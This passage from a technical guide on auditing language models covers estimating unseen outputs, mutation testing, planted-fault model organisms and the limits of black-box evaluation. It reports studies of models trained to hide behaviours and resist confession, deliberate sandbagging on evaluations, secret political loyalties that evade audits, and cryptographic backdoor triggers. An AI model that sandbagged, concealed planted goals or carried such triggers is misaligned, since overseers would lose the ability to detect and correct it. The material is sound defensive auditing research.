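An auditor may also want to forecast what a much larger sample would find. If the auditor draws a further t × n tests, the expected number of new clusters is

t·f₁ − t²·f₂ + t³·f₃ − t⁴·f₄ + …

If 30 clusters contain three tests and 20 contain four, another 500 tests (t = 0.5) should find about 60 − 12.5 + 3.75 − 1.25 = 50 new clusters. When t is above 1, the powers of t grow quickly and the forecast becomes very unstable. At t = 100, one extra cluster with three tests would add a million to the forecast.

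*Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) uses a smoothed version of this formula in KnowSum, a method for estimating how many facts a model could name. KnowSum sends the model the same request many times and discards answers that an outside source can't confirm. It then merges different names for the same thing, such as "Pythagorean theorem" and "Theorem of Pythagoras". From the number of items that occurred once, twice and so on, it estimates how many have not occurred at all.

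The smoothed estimator uses only the first k counts, where k is 6, 8 or 10. It multiplies the s-th term of the series by the probability that a binomial variable with k trials and success probability 1/(t + 1) is at least s. For t = 100 and k = 6, the first six counts get weights of 5.8, −14.3, 19.0, −14.2, 5.7 and −0.9 instead of powers of 100.

To count theorems, Li, Xin and colleagues asked each of nine models 30,000 times for a list of 20 theorem names. They accepted a name if they found it on Wikipedia, MathSciNet or ProofWiki. One count included only names containing the word "theorem", and a wider one also included lemmas, laws, conjectures and similar items.

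| Model | Theorems named | Estimated total | Named, wider count | Estimated total, wider count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 974 | 2,410 |
| GPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 | 1,266 | 1,703 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 2,289 | 2,645 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 148 | 241 | 162 | 203 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 | 122 | 478 |

GPT-4o named fewer theorems than GPT-3.5 but has a higher estimated total, because the distribution of its counts suggests a longer tail of rare theorems. An auditor who compared only the number of theorems each model named would have ranked GPT-3.5 higher.

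To check the estimator, Li, Xin and colleagues hid half, two thirds or three quarters of the replies and predicted how many theorems occurred only in the hidden part. They repeated this for 100 random splits, and the predictions were close to the truth. This is good evidence that the estimator works when the unseen part is up to three times the size of the sample. But the totals in the table use t = 100, which means predicting what another 60 million names would contain from a sample of 600,000.

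The results suggest that this is too far. Every theorem also belongs in the wider count, yet DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash have higher estimated totals for theorems alone. Similarly, the estimates for Mistral 7B are 1,723 diseases of particular body parts but only 1,276 diseases of all kinds.

Li, Xin and colleagues chose t = 100 because the estimates stopped growing at around t = 80. But the formula makes the estimate level off whatever the data are, because as t increases with k fixed at 6, the weights approach 6, −15, 20, −15, 6 and −1. The estimate would level off even for a model that never ran out of new theorems. The weights also make the estimate sensitive to small changes in the counts. In the example with 1,000 tests, five more clusters of three would raise the forecast at t = 100 by about 95.

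A list that appears complete can be misleading. Qwen2.5-7B named 763 diseases, and KnowSum estimated its total at 763, leaving none unseen. But the Disease Ontology, the reference list used to verify the names, contains 11,872, and Llama 3 70B named 1,777 in response to the same prompt. KnowSum also estimated that 95 diseases of particular body parts were unseen, although the diseases Qwen named in that category are a subset of the 763. At most, the result shows that Qwen had begun to repeat itself under this prompt. It might well have given a good answer if asked directly about a disease missing from its list.

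The estimates also depend on the prompt and the sampling settings. Clearer instructions, requests for more items at a time, and sampling at temperature 1 without top-p (rather than with more restrictive settings) all raised both the observed and the estimated number of theorems. The estimator therefore doesn't measure everything a model knows, since that total wouldn't change with the prompt.

### Questioning until nothing new appears

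Recursive questioning replaces the statistical forecast with a search. The auditor asks the model for all the facts it knows about one starting entity, as triples such as (Hammurabi, ruled, Babylon). The model then identifies which objects are named entities. The auditor adds each new one to a queue and asks about it in the same way. The search ends when the queue is empty.

Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *GPTKB v1.5*, applied this to GPT-4.1 across all subjects. Starting from the engineer Vannevar Bush, they collected 100 million triples about 6.1 million entities, which took 18 days and cost $14,136. They ended the run ten steps from the starting point, before the queue was empty, so it can't show whether the process would ever have stopped on its own.

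In *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, Giordano and Razniewski (2025) tested that on narrower subjects. They ran the search ten times on ancient Babylon, using GPT-4.1-mini at temperature 0 and starting each time from Hammurabi. All ten runs stopped by themselves after about three hours and were similar in size, averaging 1,670 entities.

Their contents were much less alike. The average overlap between two runs was 0.33, meaning that a third of the entities that either run found appeared in both under exactly the same name. For two runs of average size, that is about 830 shared entities, or half of each list. The overlap was only 0.22 for entities too obscure to have a Wikidata entry, and 0.51 for the most popular quarter. Although each run had met the stopping rule, it had missed about half of the entities that another run would find.

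Giordano and Razniewski examined 20 entities that occurred in the first run but seemed to be missing from the second. Five were there under slightly different names, and ten were missing because the second run had never reached the entity that led to them in the first. Two of the ten runs asked about the "Celestial Bull", for example, and both got the same seven facts. The other eight runs produced no facts about it, although the model could very probably have supplied them.

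They then varied the conditions. The close matches in the table compare embeddings, so they allow for different wording.

| What varied between runs | Runs that stopped | Average entities | Exact overlap | Close matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 of 10 | 1,670 | 0.33 | 58% |
| Starting entity | 10 of 10 | 1,683 | 0.33 | 58% |
| Temperature 1 for all runs | 10 of 10 | 1,706 | 0.32 | 57% |
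| Model | 6 of 12 | 1,122 | 0.27 | 50% |
| Language | 7 of 10 | 3,896 | 0.06 | 28% |

The starting entity made almost no difference, even when it was an obscure deity or a type of boundary stone. Language mattered most, with the Turkish run finding 412 entities and the Italian run reaching 11,759 before the researchers stopped it after 96 hours. They machine-translated the results into English to compare languages, which explains some of the low exact overlap but not the differences in the number of entities found.

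The average covers only models whose runs stopped. Runs with Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek-R1 and Teuken 7B were still going after 96 hours, by which time Llama 4 Scout had produced about 440,000 entities. Many were made-up identifiers or had nothing to do with Babylon, such as the Central Bank of Iraq, founded in 1947. Teuken kept adding syllables to a king's name, and each longer version counted as a new entity. In cases like these, the search continues because the model is inventing names, so a long run is not evidence that the model knows a lot.

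Merging duplicate names during the search reduces the number of entities, but a wrong merge can remove an entity from the queue and end the search too soon. Giordano, Hu and Razniewski (2026), in *GPTKB Studio*, added this step and repeated the Babylon search with Llama 3.3 70B. The average number of entities fell from 1,561 to 662, or to 1,104 in a run with a more cautious merging rule. In a sample of 61 merges, about 78% were correct. One error combined "sun god" with the particular god Shamash.

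Merging didn't guarantee that the search would stop, either. A search of gpt-oss-120b had finished in about an hour in the earlier study, but here it hit a six-hour limit both with and without merging. Searches in German and Italian, which never finished with GPT-4.1-mini, finished within three hours with Llama 3.3 70B. Whether a search stops seems to depend on the combination of model, language and set-up. Giordano and colleagues suggest watching the queue, which grows and then shrinks in a normal run but keeps growing in a failing one. They describe the result of a successful search as a lower bound on what the model holds.

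### What combining runs adds

Repeating the search can give an auditor either a more stable list or a broader one. For stability, Giordano and Razniewski grouped runs in threes and kept only the entities that occurred in all three runs of a group. Close matches rose from 58% between single runs to 75% between groups, but each group's list shrank to between 564 and 689 entities. For their published version, they kept the triples that occurred in at least three of the ten runs.

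An auditor who wants breadth should keep the triples from all runs, because together they cover much more than a single run. The ten Babylon runs produced about 11,700 triples each on average, and 53,320 different ones in total. Of these, 32,461 occurred in only one run, 8,121 in exactly two and 1,160 in all ten.

These counts allow a direct test of saturation, because the runs were independent and the auditor can treat each one as a single draw. By the Good–Turing argument, an eleventh run should add about 32,461/10, or roughly 3,200 new triples. That is more than a quarter of a typical run. The version of Chao1 for counts by run, known as Chao2, gives the minimum number still missing as

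(9/10) × 32,461² / (2 × 8,121) ≈ 58,000.

All ten runs ended with an empty queue, yet together they reached less than half of the triples that further runs would produce. Some of the remaining triples would only reword facts already found, so fewer facts than triples were missing, but the stopping rule did not indicate that anything was missing. An auditor who uses recursive questioning should therefore run it several times and apply the statistical estimate to the results.

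### When draws depend on each other

The Good–Turing derivation requires independent draws from one fixed distribution, and an auditor can easily break this condition without noticing, for example by asking for lists. A model seldom repeats an item within a list, so the twenty names in each of KnowSum's theorem lists are not independent draws.

Lists of tests can have the opposite problem. Suppose the 1,000 tests came from 50 replies with 20 tests each, and 40 clusters occurred several times but always within a single reply. Counting by reply turns these seemingly well-established clusters into singletons, raising the number of singletons from 120 to 160. The next reply should then contain about 160/50 = 3.2 new clusters, rather than the 2.4 predicted by counting tests.

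Counting by reply is the same idea as counting by run. Fuzzing researchers similarly use time intervals, for example by recording which parts of a program the inputs reached in each 15-minute period. Liyanage and colleagues propose checking such estimates by changing the size of the unit and seeing whether the answer changes. If 15-minute and 60-minute intervals give clearly different totals, the estimate is unreliable. An auditor could likewise compare the estimate from single replies with the estimate from groups of four.

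The Good–Turing estimate is less reliable when generation is adaptive, because each round changes the distribution that the next test comes from. The estimate can then be too high or too low. For example, if the auditor shows the generator its earlier tests and asks for something different, there will be few repeats. If 950 of 1,000 tests appeared only once, Good–Turing would put the missing mass at 95%, even if the generator was by then producing almost nothing but trivial variations on earlier tests.

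If the generator instead learns to favour whatever has worked, repeats become common and the missing mass looks small. Avestimehr and colleagues prove that this kind of feedback can permanently prevent a discovery. Suppose the generator writes 20 tests per round, and each test in the first round has a 1% chance of being a certain kind. If that chance halves every round because the generator is reinforcing other kinds, the expected number of occurrences over all rounds is 20 × (1% + 0.5% + 0.25% + …) = 0.4, and there is a 67% chance that the kind never occurs, however many rounds the auditor runs. Tying each round to a fixed starting distribution keeps the chance from shrinking to zero.

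Avestimehr and colleagues therefore distinguish between what a batch is missing, which is all that Good–Turing estimates, and what the whole search has yet to find. To estimate the latter, an auditor can draw a fresh batch from the current generator and count the valid tests of kinds that no earlier round produced. If 6 tests in 200 are new, the current generator produces new kinds about 3% of the time. This estimate doesn't apply to the next round, because the generator will have changed again.

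Checking errors also matter more towards the end of a search. Suppose half of a generator's output is invalid, and the checker wrongly accepts 2% of the invalid output and correctly accepts 90% of the valid output. When 10% of the output is both valid and new, about 10% of the accepted additions are mistakes. When that share falls to 1%, mistakes make up 53% of the additions. The search may still appear productive when most of its additions are invalid, so a person should read a sample of the latest ones before generating more.

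### Neither the corpus nor the audit's requirements

Even with independent draws, both rules describe only what one generator would produce under one prompt and one set of decoding settings. The training corpus can contain much more. An assistant may have learned a subject but refuse to discuss it, or rarely bring it up after post-training. A top-p limit may also exclude the subject altogether. In each case, the estimate of what is missing could approach zero even though the subject is in the corpus.

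The generator can also produce items that the corpus never contained, like the wrong birthdays mentioned earlier. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) explain such inventions by applying Good–Turing to the training data itself. An auditor who sampled such statements would keep finding new ones indefinitely, and many would come from no document. KnowSum's verification step removes names that don't exist, but confirming a name on Wikipedia doesn't prove that the corpus contained it.

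Even a huge collection of outputs does not show how much of the corpus covers each subject. Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, classified a random sample of 1,000 entities from the GPT-4.1 search. They assigned 60% to the humanities, 23.8% to the arts, 0.2% to science and none to mathematics. Much of this imbalance probably reflects the method, which follows named entities and so favours people, films and books over equations and code. The method also involves asking about each entity only once, however often the corpus mentioned it.

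Among the people with a recorded nationality, 31.5% were American, compared with about 4% of the world's population. Ghosh and colleagues think the tilt towards English-speaking countries reflects the training corpus. That is plausible, but OpenAI has not published the corpus, and the researchers who built the collection questioned the model in English. The Babylon experiments showed how much the language of the questions can change the answers.

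A low estimate of missing mass doesn't show that the tests cover what the audit requires. Suppose generator A's estimated missing mass has fallen to 2%, and the auditor gives the same instructions to generator B. Thirty of B's first 200 tests could still belong to clusters that A never produced, because the 2% applies only to A. If both generators avoid the same subject, neither estimate will reflect the gap.

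A low missing mass can justify ending generation with a particular model and prompt. The auditor should then compare the clusters with the independent list of situations the suite is supposed to cover. Another thousand tests from the same generator will probably cover few of the situations still missing, so the money is better spent paying people to write those tests.

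## Testing the test suite with planted faults

A suite can cover every situation on an auditor's list and still miss faults, because a test can reach a situation without checking what matters in it. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of model-written software tests, gives the example of a function that must return a sorted version of a list and leave the original unchanged. A test that checks only whether the result is sorted can run every line of the function, but it would still pass a faulty version that also reorders the original.

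To measure how well a suite finds faults, an auditor needs faults whose location is known. Researchers plant faults in a program or model, run the suite, and calculate its recall, the share of planted faults it finds. The practice is long established in software, but most comparable studies of language models date from 2025 and 2026.

### Mutation testing

In mutation testing, a tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, and changes one small thing in each, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus. All the tests must pass on the original program. If at least one of them fails on a mutant, the suite has "killed" that mutant. The raw mutation score is the share of all mutants that the suite kills. The normalized score is the same share, but counts only mutants whose altered code the tests run.

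Suppose a tool makes 100 mutants, and the tests run the altered code in 80 of them and kill 60. The raw score is 60%, and the normalized score is 75% (60 of the 80 reached). The tests never reached 20 of the surviving mutants, which is a gap in coverage. They ran the other 20 without failing, so their checks are too weak.

Some mutants can't be killed because the change doesn't affect what the program does. If a loop counts up from 0 in steps of one, it stops at the same point whether the condition is "less than 10" or "not equal to 10". Someone should therefore inspect the surviving mutants before counting them as failures of the suite.

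Mutants are useful only if test suites that kill them also tend to find real bugs. Two older studies, mostly of tests written by people, found that the links between coverage, mutation score and real-bug detection largely vanished among suites of the same size. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) revisited the question for tests written by 11 language models. Two of the models ran both with and without reasoning, which made 13 settings. The models wrote 101,123 tests for 318 Java methods with known bugs. A suite detected a bug if at least one test passed on the repaired method and failed on the buggy one.

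When the models had seen the repaired code, the settings with higher scores also tended to detect more real bugs.

| Average score of a setting's suites | Correlation with share of real bugs detected |
|---|---|
| Raw mutation score | 0.863 |
| Branch coverage (outcomes of decisions in the code that the tests reach) | 0.861 |
| Statement coverage | 0.617 |
| Normalized mutation score | 0.493 (not statistically significant) |

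The strongest correlations stayed fairly high when every suite had the same number of tests. But with only 13 data points, the 95% interval for the raw mutation score's correlation runs from about 0.6 to 0.96. Mutants were also no better for ranking the generators than branch coverage, which takes less effort to measure.

Within a single model, mutation scores correlated only weakly with bug detection. Each model wrote one suite per method, so the samples from one model differed mainly in which methods they included. The result shows that a high score on some methods was a poor sign that the model would catch the bugs in those methods. The study didn't test whether raising the mutation score of a suite for the same method would help it catch more bugs.

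Coverage was also uninformative when the models saw the buggy code. In one case, a faulty method treated two identical pieces of text as different because the program stored them in different formats. The model took this for the intended behaviour and wrote a test that required it. Mutation testing can't help here, because it starts from a suite that passes, and any test that exposed the existing bug would fail.

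Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, used 46 planted faults to compare test writers. Tests by a model that started afresh from the specification caught more of the faults than tests by the model that had built the software, though they occasionally contained a wrong expected answer. Using a verifier from a different provider brought no further gain. This doesn't refute the case for mixing model families, because the builder's programs were correct and so left little chance to catch a misreading of the specification shared by a builder and verifier from the same family.

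### Checking the expected answers

A test with a wrong expected answer fails correct and faulty programs alike, so it can look excellent at finding faults. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, measured how much this can distort results, using tests that two Qwen models wrote for competitive-programming problems. A common shortcut is to run each new input through one program that the competition accepted and treat its output as correct, but the input may be invalid. If the problem requires a positive number and the input is zero, the accepted program might print anything, and many faulty programs will print something else.

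The researchers compared three generated inputs with a larger set that also included six altered versions of them. From each set, they selected up to three tests that caught faulty programs, then scored these tests on other faulty programs. Without redoing the selection, they then ran the tests on more accepted programs and removed any test on which those programs crashed or disagreed.

On the 114 tasks reserved for evaluation, adding the altered inputs seemed to raise the share of faulty programs caught by 11.6 percentage points for one model and 12.6 for the other. Only about 2 points of that gain remained after the check, and on the 142 development tasks none of it did. With the same budget, generating nine inputs independently did 6 to 19 points better than altering three. A second accepted program was enough to expose most of the false gain.

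The check makes few mistakes overall. Two doctoral students reviewed 300 of the disputed inputs, and the researchers estimate from this that both reviewers would call about 94% of such inputs invalid and that under 4% were valid. Among disputed inputs from independent generation, however, they estimate that 28% were valid, based on a sample of 50. The check may therefore have removed good tests from the better method and made its advantage look too small.

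In another experiment, the models wrote tests over three rounds and received feedback after each round on which faulty programs their inputs had caught. This lowered one model's score by 6.1 points and raised the other's by 2.7, compared with independent generation. Scrambled feedback, which matched inputs to the wrong faults, had almost the same effects (−6.2 and +3.2 points). Most of the change therefore came from working in rounds or from general signs of progress, not from the details of the feedback. On 138 further tasks, real feedback did better than scrambled feedback by 2.0 and 0.3 points, which the researchers consider inconclusive.

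In an audit of a language model, the judge takes the place of the expected answer. If the judge mistakes reasonable behaviour for misconduct, a generator that learns to provoke such mistakes will seem to improve. After finalising the suite, the auditor should have a person or a different judge recheck the failures the suite found.

### Language models with planted behaviours

The counterpart of a mutant is a model organism, a model that researchers have trained to show a known behaviour. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 model organisms from Llama 3.3 70B, using 14 behaviours that included flattery, invented citations and a hidden dislike of AI regulation. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents that described it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess.

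An auditing agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run succeeded if any guess matched the planted behaviour.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Generating the user's messages, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
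| Supplying the start of a reply, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri's standard seeds | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools use only the model's outputs. Without the helper model, they did no better than ordinary chat, so most of the gain came from trying many different prompts. Tools that read or change the model's internal activity raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest kind of model, but lowered it by almost four points on models with the stronger training against confession.

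Petri's usefulness varied with the behavior being audited, which its overall score doesn't show. With Petri's transcripts, the agent detected excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 using chat alone. But it detected a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60 using chat alone. An auditor who chose tools by overall success would drop Petri and lose its advantage on deference.

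The agent also misread evidence it already had. Some Petri summaries described a model growing steadily more enthusiastic, which was the planted behaviour, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy. Auditors should therefore record whether the tests triggered each planted fault, whether the judge flagged it, and whether the final report identified it correctly.

These success rates also depend on the set-up. Every model had a planted behaviour, and the agent was instructed to find it. The study therefore can't show how often the agent would report a planted behaviour in a normal model.

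### Counting false alarms

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a blind test at the UK AI Security Institute that included normal models. One team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some evaluations. The other three were normal but had harmless oddities, such as using double negatives, that might look suspicious. A second team tried to tell them apart using their outputs and internal activity. It caught one underperforming model, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three normal ones, so it classified only one of the five correctly. When the team could also train the models on a few correct answers, it classified two correctly.

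A test suite that flags all five models when only two have planted faults still has a recall of 100%, so an auditor should report the false-alarm rate next to recall. Even if none of 20 normal models triggers an alarm, the upper 95% confidence limit on that rate is 14%. A finding that doesn't match the planted fault may also be real, because the original model can have problems of its own, so someone should check it before counting it as a false alarm.

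Five models are too few for a reliable detection rate, as Taylor and colleagues acknowledge. Sheshadri and colleagues describe an earlier blind game in which three of four teams found a hidden objective, but that sample is also too small.

### Outputs, internals and training data

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) says that outside auditors generally see only a model's outputs before release. How much they lose by not seeing its internals depends partly on whether the model's explanations are true. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules, such as whether to buy a car. An agent saw ten decisions and had to predict others. When the models gave true explanations, asking for them worked at least as well as any tool that examined internals. When the models gave false explanations or none, the best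 internal tools improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, and several others gave no reliable benefit.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, found a similar pattern in 163 models with planted medical biases about a patient's sex, age or race. The more often the bias appeared in a model's written reasoning, the more successful an output-only audit was (rank correlation 0.79). High recall on such models may partly reflect how often their reasoning includes the bias, and a test suite could do much worse on a model whose reasoning omits it.

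Training data can reveal what a model's outputs don't. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to favour one politician under narrow conditions. Five output-only techniques detected this favouritism only when the auditors knew which politician to ask about, and even then the highest detection rate was 17%.

Lamerton and Roger also had a model rate 100 random training conversations for how concerning they were. When planted examples made up 12.5% of the data, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were planted. At 6.25% it was three of five, and at 3.125% one of three. A sample of 100 would contain about 12, 6 and 3 planted examples on average, so the top rating caught very roughly a third to a half of them. Catching that many may be enough, because one real example can justify an investigation. But Lamerton and Roger warn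 that the monitor might miss training data that a developer or attacker wrote to look harmless.

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) tested an agent that could see the training data and query the model before and after training. The agent caught 50% of harmful training jobs and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones. If one job in 100 were harmful, only about a third of its flags would be correct.

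### What 18 out of 20 means

If a suite finds 18 of 20 planted faults, its observed recall is 90%, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 70% to 97%. If it found 180 of 200, the interval would be 85% to 93%.

If the 20 faults are five behaviours, each planted in four ways, the correction for families of related prompts applies here. With a correlation of 0.5 within each group of four, the faults provide about as much information as eight independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 56% to 98%. Repeated runs don't solve this problem because they don't add behaviours. *AuditBench* has 896 runs for each set of tools but only 14 behaviours.

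An overall recall figure can also hide a weakness. The suite might have found all 15 faults that appear in ordinary conversation but only three of the five that appear under special conditions. Recall for those five would be 60%, with an interval from 23% to 88%. The auditor should publish results for each kind of fault, even if the intervals are wide.

Planting more faults of the same kinds doesn't show how well the suite finds other kinds. A suite with 90% recall on flattery and invented citations may have no test that could reveal a bias in medical advice. The auditor also can't use the recall figure to estimate how many natural faults remain unless natural faults are as easy to find as the planted ones. If they are harder to find, a suite with 90% recall that found nine natural faults may have missed more than one.

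### Are planted faults realistic?

There is good reason to doubt that planted faults are representative of natural ones. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in 61 small models. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that versions of the same quirk appeared about equally often. Tools that examine a model's internals still found some versions far more easily than others. The quirk was often harder to find when the researchers mixed it into the model's original post-training data, which is closer to how a natural fault might arise. It was also usually harder to find in 96 further models that had learned it by imitating another model. The study mainly concerns internal tools, because ordinary outputs gave almost no clue to most of the quirks.

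In *AuditBench*, how the behaviours were planted also affected audits that used outputs. Average success across tools was 51.3% on the easiest kind of model and 22.2% on the hardest. With the same tools and behaviours, an auditor could report a recall of about 45% on a test set of 80% easy models and 20% hard ones, but only about 28% if those proportions were reversed.

Planting can also damage a model in other ways. Wang and colleagues found that the general chat scores of 80 *Pando* models had dropped to about 86% of the original model's, and that their written reasoning had become much easier to tell apart from the original's. Such damage doesn't always make a planted fault easier to find. Among models with a racial bias, an internal tool detected more of the bias in those that had kept more medical skill, but among models with a gender bias, it detected less in those that had kept better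 chat quality. An auditor therefore can't correct for unrealistic planting by subtracting a fixed amount from recall.

It is better to plant each behaviour in several ways and report the lowest recall as well as the average. Before using a planted model, the auditor should check that the behaviour appears when it should and not otherwise, and that the model hasn't become less capable in general. Wang and colleagues repaired some of the damage by averaging a planted model's parameters with those of the original. In one case, moving the parameters a fifth of the way back to their original values hardly changed how often the planted bias appeared.

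Someone other than the auditor should plant the faults, because an auditor who knows what they are will tend to write tests for them. The people planting the faults should include some models without planted faults and reveal nothing until the auditor has finalised the suite and submitted a report. They will need new faults for the next round, because the auditor will know the old ones.

The auditor should add failures found in real use. Zhao and colleagues could test against real bugs because they had each method before and after its repair. For a language model, the auditor can use an older version with a documented failure and a later version in which the developer fixed it. A good suite should flag the failure only in the older version, and the suite's writers should not have seen the incident report.

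Suppose the suite that found 18 of 20 planted faults finds only four of ten real failures. The 95% confidence intervals for the two detection rates are 70–97% and 17–69%, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference, and the planted faults were probably easier to find. The real failures are also a biased sample, because each was visible enough for someone to notice and report.

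## Rare and hidden behaviour that sampling does not reach

A test suite that finds most planted faults can still miss one that appears only under a single unusual condition, called the trigger. The trigger might be a phrase, a date, a file format or a combination of ordinary details. Without it, the model may answer exactly as a safe model would.

Testing a wide range of topics gives little protection against missing behaviour that depends on a combination of details. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a request is in Welsh, concerns tax law and comes from a user who claims to be a nurse. If each detail appears independently in 1% of tests, a suite of 10,000 tests includes about 100 with each one, so its coverage looks broad. But only about one test in a million has all three, so the suite has about a 1% chance of containing the trigger.

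### Two models with the same answers

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, derives limits on what an auditor can learn in this situation by comparing a safe model with an unsafe one that differs from it only on triggers. Triggers make up a share ε of the test inputs but a larger share δ of the inputs in real use. Each trigger adds an expected harm L, on a scale from 0 to 1, so the two models' risks in use differ by δL.

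An auditor who draws m tests at random misses every trigger with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ. The answers then give no way to tell the models apart, and any method of analysis has to produce the same estimate for both. If the safe model's risk is 0 and the unsafe one's is 10%, an estimate of 0 is 10 percentage points too low for the unsafe model, and an estimate of 5% is 5 points out for both. Srivastava proves that for at least one of the models, the expected error is no smaller than

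(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ.

With δ = 10%, L = 1, a trigger rate of one in a million and 10,000 tests, this limit is about 2.5 points. However, the proof could give a limit twice as large. The errors of any common estimate on the two models add up to at least δL, so their average is at least δL/2. The limit in this example is therefore about 5 points, and an auditor could do as well by answering "5%" without running any tests.

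If each test independently has probability ε of including a trigger, the chance that m tests include at least one is 1 − (1 − ε)ᵐ. Reaching a 95% chance takes about 3/ε tests, by the same arithmetic as the rule of three.

| Trigger rate in tests | Chance of meeting it in 10,000 tests | Tests for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | over 99.9% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | 300,000 |
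| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 3 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.001% | 3 billion |

If a hundred auditors each ran 10,000 different tests on a model with a trigger that appears in one test in a million, about one of them would encounter it. That auditor would probably see a single failure and might dismiss it as the judge's mistake. The others could measure a low missing mass without having encountered the trigger, because it can lie within a kind of test they have already seen many times.

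### Auditors who adapt, and triggers with a key

Auditors don't have to sample at random, since they can follow up on odd replies. For an auditor who adapts, Srivastava imagines a trigger set by a random hash function, a rule that assigns every input a random-looking number between 0 and 1. Inputs with a number below ε are triggers. Earlier replies reveal nothing about which new inputs those are, so m tests find a trigger with probability at most mε. The worst-case expected error is at least

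(εL/4)(1 − mε).

This bound is much weaker because it contains ε instead of δ. With ε at one in a million and 10,000 tests, the bound is about one in four million, and an auditor who always reported zero risk would be wrong by only one in a million on average. The hash scatters triggers evenly over all inputs, so they are as rare in use as in tests. But a service with a billion requests a day would still receive such a trigger about a thousand times daily.

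Srivastava uses cryptography to make triggers that are rare in tests but common in use, even against an auditor who adapts. A trapdoor one-way function is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without a secret key. Each input to the model has two parts, and the input is a trigger if applying the function to the second part gives the first. Someone with the key can find a matching second part for any first part, so every request in use can be a trigger. If each part is 128 bits long, an auditor's random guess succeeds about once in 3 × 10³⁸ attempts. No auditor with realistic computing power could distinguish the two models appreciably better than by chance.

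The result holds only if such functions exist, which cryptographers generally assume but nobody has proved, and if the auditor cannot run the function. An auditor who could run it could choose any second part, calculate the first and submit the pair as a trigger. An auditor with the model's weights might be able to extract the function from them, so the result mainly applies to tests of a closed model that someone has deliberately sabotaged. Ordinary users would never type a matching pair by accident.

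### Triggers that an auditor can guess

Srivastava acknowledges that the bounds concern worst-case models and don't imply that typical trained models contain such triggers. In the worst case, the auditor has no clues, because the unsafe model behaves perfectly on all other inputs and the hash is unrelated to meaning. A trigger that a model picks up from ordinary text may well leave clues. In the Welsh example, each detail might make the misbehaviour slightly more likely by itself. The auditor could then look for the language first, then the subject, then the claimed job. With 100 options for each, that takes about 300 comparisons instead of a million, although each comparison may need many samples to reveal a small difference.

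Careful design also helps when no detail has an effect on its own. With 100 languages, 100 subjects and 100 jobs, an auditor can arrange 10,000 tests so that every pair of details occurs exactly once. The auditor would certainly find a trigger that needs two of these details, but would test only 1% of the combinations of three.

Srivastava gives two practical examples, a self-driving car that developers rarely test in snow and a language model that they rarely test on toxic language. Random sampling from the usual tests would miss these conditions, but they are easy to guess, and anyone who thought of snow could add a hundred snowy drives. Guessing is less reliable when someone has hidden a trigger on purpose. Lamerton and Roger's auditors detected a secret political loyalty only when they knew which politician to ask about. An auditor should therefore publish the conditions and combinations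 the test suite tried, so that readers can see which triggers it could have found.

### When the same request fails only occasionally

A model draws its replies at random, so a failure can also be rare among the replies to a single request. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five open-weight models. They compared one reply, made by always choosing the most likely token, with 10,000 replies at temperature 1.

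| Model | Requests with a harmful single reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column is very sensitive to the judge's errors. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, it would flag at least one reply for 63% of requests even if the model never did anything harmful. An auditor who repeats this experiment should have people read the flagged replies when a request has only one or two of them.

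Collecting 10,000 replies to every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They averaged a model's internal activity on unsafe examples, subtracted the average on safe ones, and added the difference to the model's activity as it wrote. This produced an unsafe version in which harmful replies were common. They then multiplied each harmful reply by a weight, its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the version that wrote it. Suppose 250 of 500 replies are harmful, and each is 5,000 times less likely under the original model. The estimated rate is

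250 × (1/5,000) / 500 = 0.0001,

or one in 10,000. With 500 ordinary replies, there would be only a 5% chance of seeing even one failure.

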